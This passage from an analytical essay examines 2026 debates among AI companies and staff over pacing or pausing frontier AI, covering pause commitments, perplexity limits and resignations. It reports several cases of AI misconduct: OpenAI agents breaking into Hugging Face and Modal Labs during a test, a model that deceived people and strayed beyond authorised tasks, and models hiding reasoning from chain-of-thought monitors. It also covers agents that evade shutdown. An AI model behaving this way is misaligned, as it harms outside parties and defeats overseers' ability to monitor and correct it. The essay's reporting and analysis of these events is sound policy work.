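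Amodei gave three reasons in the November essay for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first is a reason not to pause alone, but it is much weaker if China verifiably pauses too. The second means that a delay is justified only if it makes people sufficiently safer. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third. Amodei added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". He therefore accepts a unilateral halt on one condition, but Anthropic would decide whether it was met.

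Lifland mainly objects that Amodei relies too little on international agreement. Amodei wrote that with the right choices the risks can be "very small", and he rarely mentioned international coordination. Lifland admits that Amodei never says a domestic slowdown would be enough, but thinks he implies it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

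Amodei wants to coordinate with China, which was the third step of his September plan, but he and Lifland disagree about whether coordination is necessary or merely helpful. The answer depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose the United States is one year ahead. If alignment needs one more year of work, American companies can slow down by themselves and still finish first. If it needs five more years, their lead will be gone after the first, and they must then get China to slow down, fall behind, or accept the risk of continuing before alignment is solved.

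Mowshowitz similarly complained that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He agreed that careless developers could make the risk much worse, but that claim is weaker than the one Amodei's strategy depends on.

### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI raised the possibility of slowing down a few days before Amodei's September essay. In a company post that Huamani quotes, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". He also supported mandatory national safety requirements and working with rival companies, with or without the government's help. He was asking for a way to make the decision later, but unlike Amodei, he included stopping as an option.

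Altman endorsed Amodei's essay the day it appeared, in a reply that the blogger Manton Reece reproduced in a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators employee-like access. He later said that AI progress would remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough) have significant costs. He thought pacing was well worth it and that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness.

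The slowdown Altman describes would be a by-product of safety work, and progress during it could still be faster than today's, as in Dean Ball's version. Amodei wants companies to slow down to make time for safety work, so he would presumably want a slowdown even if the safety checks were quick.

On November 18, Altman told the New York Times that control of the future could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

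Twelve days later they published a joint proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still considered it imperative to build smarter AI, and credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But they wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

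Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They also argued that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind.

This is a form of conditional pause, although Altman says that pacing does not mean stopping. A company that reached a limit without adequate safeguards would have to halt work on more capable models until it had them. Companies would avoid halting only if they always had adequate safeguards before reaching each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit. Without those details, other companies can't tell how much they would be agreeing to slow down.

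### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Companies that agree on a limit need a way to measure how close they are to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity on November 22, which measures how well a model has learned to predict data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most methods used in modern AI draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data.

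A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a model reads four tokens and had given the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Inverting these gives 2, 4, 2 and 4, whose product is 64. Because there are four tokens, the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

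Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), its loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). Small differences in loss can therefore accompany large differences in ability, so companies would have to set the limit precisely.

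Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and was eager to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it is measured after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. A limit based on loss would treat OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 the same, since both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a capability index in Kaplan's post and o1 scores 142.5.

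Companies could also game the measure. For instance, a company might train a model to be slightly worse at predicting the kind of text used in the test, without reducing its useful abilities. The model's score would then stay within the limit.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could keep making their models more capable without crossing the limit. He warned that this path might be more dangerous.

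In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If a capability score would otherwise rise by 10 points a year, it would still rise by about 5 with perplexity capped. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result also applies to the leading companies' models, which he doubts. The effect could be even smaller, because companies under a cap would move money and staff into methods the cap allowed.

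Each company also tests its models on its own code, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose a model gives every correct token in one codebase a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. In a second codebase, half the tokens are routine and the model predicts them with certainty, while the rest are as hard as before. The same model's perplexity there is 2. A common limit would therefore require every company to use the same test, perhaps one that an outside evaluator keeps secret.

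These objections count heavily against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, is for each company to adopt common limits based on loss "and other measurements". A limit based on loss also has an advantage over one based on computing power. Tenobrus of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wasn't sure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A company that learned to train the same model with half the computing power could get round a compute limit, but the improvement would show up in its models' loss.

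### Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's leaders

Musk reposted Amodei's September essay with the words "Dario is right", endorsing its plan without saying which parts xAI would carry out. In an interview with the Economist that summer, which Huamani quotes, he had said he doubted that government officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release, and he had suggested giving competitors "a week or two" to review each new model.

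Competitors have the skill and motivation to find faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them. Embedded evaluators would have less to gain from a rival's delay. Musk's reviews would also do little to slow development, since a company could work on its next model while waiting for a review.

Hassabis replied that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that supervises American brokers. It would develop tests in areas relevant to national security. He thought the industry would probably have to fund it so that it could attract skilled staff and run large tests. Such a body could help to verify a slowdown, but it would cause one only if its tests could delay a model.

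Microsoft is harder to classify as a frontier AI company, and its leaders gave more qualified support. Nadella, its chief executive, welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he insisted that a handful of organisations must not control the process, and wanted broad representation from other companies, countries and academia. Broad representation would make pacing fairer to those outside the leading companies, but would also be likely to make an agreement take longer.

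Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, agreed with the goal of developing advanced AI safely. That doesn't amount to agreeing to slow down, since Zuckerberg also says he wants safe AI. Suleyman's main concern was that developers treat models as if they were people, which he thought made the safety risks worse. He singled out Anthropic's Claude.

### Why Zuckerberg and Huang disagree

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive "to move at the pace required to train its models safely", and can do so on its own. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he said companies could pause development over safety concerns. So he accepts unilateral pauses, whereas most of the other leaders want a coordinated slowdown and regard pausing alone as ineffective or too great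 a sacrifice.

He thinks companies already have strong reasons to be careful. One is demand. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as writing, "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them". The other is the "significant liability" that companies face if their models cause harm. In the two-company game, both pressures would lower the payoff from racing carelessly. If they lowered it enough, each company would choose a safe pace whatever its rival did, and nobody would need an agreement.

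This works best for harm that customers notice. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will probably buy a different agent next time. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have rejected them, and the victim was another company. Customers have even less influence over models that a developer uses only internally to build better models, and Amodei wants to slow that kind of development.

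Companies can be held liable for harm to outsiders, but only up to what they can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion caused an accident that did $10 trillion of damage, it would pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so it would have too little reason to prevent the accident. In his November essay, Amodei supports keeping liability but argues that society also needs regulation.

Zuckerberg is right that a company can slow down without waiting for the others. If the main danger comes from a company's own models, the company could prevent much of it by slowing down, even if no one else did. But even if Meta trained its models as slowly as safety required, that would not protect anyone from a careless rival.

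Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further and said AI companies should "run as fast as they can", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Huang also said that market forces were already in place and that "we don’t need any new laws". He argued that companies can have both innovation and safety, and that each should pace itself until it is confident of releasing something the market would appreciate.

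Huang is an influential outsider, since Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which other companies train their models. His test also applies later in development than Zuckerberg's, because he spoke about when to release models, while Zuckerberg wrote about training them safely. A company can run a dangerous model for months before it has anything to release.

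## Resignations, personal essays and the pressures on staff who speak

In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported warnings from three insiders. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped companies would slow down voluntarily. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation Axios reported, thought the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a personal essay that people could lose control of AI, but he did not ask for slower progress, so the headline doesn't fit him. Individuals can explain their reasons in more detail than a survey allows, but three people are too few to show what thousands of their colleagues think.

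### Pachocki's essay

In *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on September 6, 2026, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means training models with more computing power. His wording allows full-speed scaling for a while yet and slower scaling after that, so he was not asking companies to stop.

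Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", meaning standards that a company must meet before it continues development. He wanted these standards to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Few company leaders offer to slow down alone, though OpenAI would decide when it needed to do so.

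Pachocki's main worry is that developers are losing their best way of checking on models. A reasoning model works through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise these steps in training, so that a model has no incentive to leave misaligned aims out of them. He gave three reasons why the steps are becoming less reliable as evidence. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any steps down.

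Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found a circular argument in Pachocki's essay. Pachocki wants development to slow, but his strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI. Speeding up only defensive models would help, but a model that can find security holes to repair can also find them to exploit. Pachocki wrote that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, but he did not explain how anyone could tell when it had.

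He also gave a player's view of the two-company game. He wrote that OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he denied that a great acceleration is necessarily the right choice for researchers collectively.

### Ball's essay

Ball wrote about "self-sovereign" agents, AI systems that earn money, pay for their own computing power and spread across many data centres, so nobody can simply switch them off. He thinks such agents will emerge regardless of regulation. He proposed permanent identifiers that would tie most agents to a responsible person and mark the rest as independent. Authorities could then freeze a criminal agent's assets and shut it out of the legitimate economy.

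Ball had signed the July statement, so he does want the option to slow down later. But his essay shows that people who fear losing control of AI don't always ask for more time. If agents will escape however fast AI is developed, a slowdown can't prevent that, though it could give people longer to build the identification system.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Coxon, who was 27 and worked on pretraining, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had spent three years in total, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

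Coxon's request was more cautious than that sentence suggests. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable. He doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and thought that preventing one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban would be a pause, but he presented it as something that could prove necessary, not as an immediate demand. Days later, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he told the BBC that failing to slow AI development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term. Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public unsure what to do next. That is partly fair, because he did not say how long a ban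 should last, what should trigger it or who would enforce it.

Coxon's case rests on the pressure to race, not on misconduct he saw at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would come to cut corners. By his own account he had been there only four months, though the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, relays a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two. He knew OpenAI for much longer, so his judgement of that company deserves more weight.

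People who stayed at Anthropic then publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. The reporter who had interviewed Coxon told PBS News Hour that colleagues could have distanced themselves from him instead.

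Those who replied shared Coxon's fear more than they supported stopping development. Hubinger did not call for a ban in his reply, and he thought Anthropic was trying its best. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* observed that he and Coxon believe much the same about the danger, but only Hubinger considers the race a good enough reason to keep working. Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon, but he still rejects a halt.

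Sincere insiders can be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal estimate, and outsiders can't check how he reached it.

### The dispute at OpenAI in 2024

Others had resigned before Coxon. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's work on aligning superhuman AI, left the company within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety but did not ask it to stop training models. He joined Anthropic within weeks. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, partly because of its reputation for safety, but he then left the industry.

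The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from it.

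The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is very weak evidence of what they thought, because even a threat that the company never carried out could have kept them quiet.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked companies for four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
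- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signers explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal. They did not ask for slower development. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all withheld their names. Fewer than a quarter of those who signed the July 2026 statement withheld theirs. Staff may have become less afraid, but the 2024 signers were also criticising their employers, while the July signers had their employers' approval and were asking the government for help.

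### What keeps staff quiet and what makes them speak

Even without a gag clause, equity still gives staff a reason to delay leaving. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any stock vests, and Coxon told Axios that he left two months short of that. He gave up money to leave, which is good evidence that he was sincere. He also no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation, which counters the suspicion that he was advertising the company's technology. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies.

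Most people would presumably wait for their equity to vest before resigning. A resignation may therefore come months after the worry that caused it, and several resignations close together may reflect a vesting schedule as much as a new danger.

Confidentiality limits what staff can say. Pachocki expects progress to continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, "based on internal results" that he did not publish. A junior researcher with the same results would be even less free to describe them. Outsiders therefore hear many of insiders' beliefs and probability estimates, but much less of the evidence behind them.

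Some staff risk their immigration status as well as their income. A person on an H-1B work visa who loses a job in the United States generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor. The Global AI Talent Tracker suggests that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the country studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, but the others have more to lose by angering an employer, so public testimony probably underrepresents them.

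Loyalty and reputation also matter. In his essay, Ball apologised for avoiding the subject of escaped agents. He wrote that in 2024 and 2025 it was almost impossible to acknowledge a serious AI risk without being called a "doomer", and that the label reduced a person's influence. He and others in AI policy therefore spoke more frankly in private than in public. OpenAI has since given his team a blog, and Ball (2026) explained in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the blog's posts convey only their authors' views. Such an arrangement makes it easier for staff to speak because the company doesn't have to defend what they write.

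Other factors also make alarm more visible. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so its researchers' fears are a poor guide to opinion at Meta or xAI. Coxon himself wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Undecided people are also easy to miss, because people rarely resign over indecision and such doubts rarely become news. A few hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

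Differences in who speaks publicly can make support look much higher or lower than it is. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 200 (20%) want a slowdown and 800 don't. If one in 20 supporters and one in 200 opponents speak publicly, the public hears from ten supporters and four opponents, and support appears to be 71%. If supporters fear for their jobs, so that only one in 200 of them speaks while one in 50 opponents does, the public hears from one supporter and 16 opponents, and support appears to be 6%.

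Publicity adds another distortion. By September 13, paddo reports, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February. *Anthropic AI safety researcher says "world is in peril"* (Pring, 2026) reports that Sharma gave that warning and planned to study poetry. Coxon had prepared his exit better, since the Wall Street Journal ran an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. Paddo credits the attention mainly to the colleagues who agreed with Coxon, and calls their replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private belief once they see others doing so. If that is right, the replies show that worry had been hidden, but they are weaker evidence than if the same number of colleagues had spoken up independently.

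### The conditional pledge

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. A researcher who agreed with him might still think that quitting alone would achieve nothing. The May 2026 proposal for a conditional walkout, mentioned earlier, offered a way around this problem.

Under one proposal, researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only once enough of their peers across all the frontier companies had made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out against their managers' wishes, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had pledged at each company without naming the companies. The proposal is based partly on the example of biologists who agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that natural defences might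 fail to stop.

The two-company game, with each company's researchers treated as one player, shows why the condition helps. If both groups pledge, both companies slow down and each group gets 3. If either group refuses, nobody stops work and each gets 1. This rules out the outcome where one company slows down alone and its researchers get 0, while the other races ahead and its researchers get 4. Pledging is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better whenever the other group pledges.

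This works only if people keep their promises. Once the walkout begins, a group that quietly stays at work gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Individuals also have a reason to let others take the risk. If a company's threshold is 200 pledges and 250 people sign, any one of them could have refused to sign, kept a safe job and still seen the walkout happen.

One objection to the proposal was that if progress depends mainly on computing power and data, a company could carry on without many of its researchers. The proposal's author replied that the companies still need them, but conceded that the time when a walkout would have a major effect may be running out.

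According to OpenAI figures from September, reported by Kahn, the company's AI agents were supplying 3.1 workdays of research effort for every workday of human labour. If the two kinds of workday were equally valuable, people would be doing about 24% of the work, and a walkout by half of them would remove about 12%. The real loss would be larger, because people still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human help at least once. But the agents' share is growing, so the same walkout would probably achieve less each year.

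Another objection was that companies with fewer worried staff could catch up. The commenter who raised it cited an index of model capability on which OpenAI's best model scored 160, Meta's 155 and xAI's 154. The leaders were gaining 13.6 points a year, so Meta was about four months behind and xAI about five. A year-long walkout would need their researchers too, and xAI's staff were absent from the much milder July statement. The author's plan already included both companies, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek, because they could otherwise catch up. Staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek might face government scrutiny for taking part.

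The pledge would also face the pressures that keep people quiet now. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs and, in some cases, their visas. The organisers would have to confirm that each person worked at a frontier company, and the author knew of no risk-free way to check a work email address. A leaked list would expose people who had promised to stop work before anyone else had stopped. Some Google DeepMind staff are trying a more familiar form of collective action, a union drive that Tech Policy Press describes as an effort to gain more control over AI technology.

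The proposal's author thought that even a failed pledge would be informative, because a lack of signatures would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself. It would show that few researchers were willing to take part on those terms. But without the survey the author wanted to run first, it would not show whether they opposed a slowdown, feared for their jobs or doubted that their rivals would sign.

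## What the companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026, citing safety. Earlier that year, both had moved away from written promises to stop or step aside. The delays have been fairly short. One forecasting group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous AI by two or three days.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

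In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety.

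In the two-company game, this promise would end the race because one company would join the other. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. Anthropic was the obvious candidate by January 2026, when Amodei thought powerful AI could be two years away. OpenAI could have argued that "could be" doesn't mean a better-than-even chance, or that it didn't trust Anthropic's safety work.

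The offer does not appear in *Our principles* (2026), which Altman published in April. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, pointed out the omission and noted that OpenAI was by then in major competition with several rivals. Altman did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This prediction about acting with others commits OpenAI to much less than its 2018 promise to act alone if a condition held.

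### OpenAI's critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI considers a model critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and exploit them without help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it has specified safeguards that would meet its standard for critical models.

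This commits OpenAI to a unilateral pause, but the company decides when the pause starts and ends. On a literal reading, it could end the pause once it had specified adequate safeguards, before building them. Its separate duty to reduce risks during development makes that reading less plausible.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's commitment was more detailed, though it always had an exception. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, matched dangerous levels of capability with required safeguards. If one of its models needed a security standard that Anthropic could not yet meet, and a new model in pretraining proved at least as capable, the company promised that "we will pause training" until the standard was in place.

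The exception, in a footnote, was that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protections and put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as reckless scaling by a clearly bad actor, and that Anthropic widened it in the second version of the policy.

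On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced these rules with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security.

| Situation | Old policy (version 2.2) | New policy (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
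| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause training if the required security isn't ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Rivals are close and all have strong safeguards | Pause training if the required security isn't ready | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | May lower its requirements, but must admit the risk and lobby for regulation | No promise to delay |

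The last row matters most, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second row may seldom apply, since Anthropic would need strong evidence about the safeguards of every rival at that level. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

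Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition with other developers. It argued, as Favaro and Clark did later, that stopping alone could help the least careful developers. It also argued that a careful company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

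Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. In a post about the new version, the company gave biology as an example (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that no company could reach the highest security levels alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, judges that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

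Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Version 3.0 drops this threshold and keeps a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

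Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the new policy. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and gave other companies an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting a high risk but defending release anyway would attract less attention. They later viewed the policy more positively, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. They also valued Anthropic's new duty to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. But the old promise can't have given rivals much reason to slow down if outside experts already doubted it.

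### OpenAI's delays

| Date (2026) | Action | Length or condition | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses model training | Unclear | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI pauses its largest planned reinforcement learning run | While it strengthens safeguards | Dangerous cyber capabilities and the July attack |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra follows in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
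| November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Safeguards must keep up with capabilities |
| November | Anthropic waits before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days for each model | An experiment in pacing |

Axios reported that OpenAI's agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, during the July attack on Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. On July 25, Fortune reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its critical threshold.

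On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after recent tests, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI was pausing some work and slowing Astra down, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026).

On August 18, OpenAI announced wider changes. It had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and was tightening its models' access to networks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to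 Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level.

OpenAI therefore acted on its written threshold before it was certain that Astra had reached it. This is the best evidence so far that a safety policy can slow a frontier company. But "pausing some work" may be less than the halt OpenAI had promised, and outsiders can't see what continued. The company also began rewriting the rule within two weeks of first applying it. The new version could be stricter or looser, but a rival would be unwise to rely on a commitment that changes once it starts to restrict the company's work.

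The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not necessarily stop the research behind it.

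The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than any of these decisions. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put its computing overhead at about 20%. If that applied to all of the company's research, and computing power were the only limit, experiments that used to take a year would take more than 14 months. Unlike a one-time delay, the overhead lasts as long as the monitoring continues. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has said that its pauses in training and evaluating its most capable models also hurt its competitive position.

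### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

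He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

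Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That is about 2% of the roughly 5,600 Anthropic staff listed on LinkedIn in July, but they came from the teams that make models more capable. If they stay in their new jobs, the transfer could have a longer effect than the training delay.

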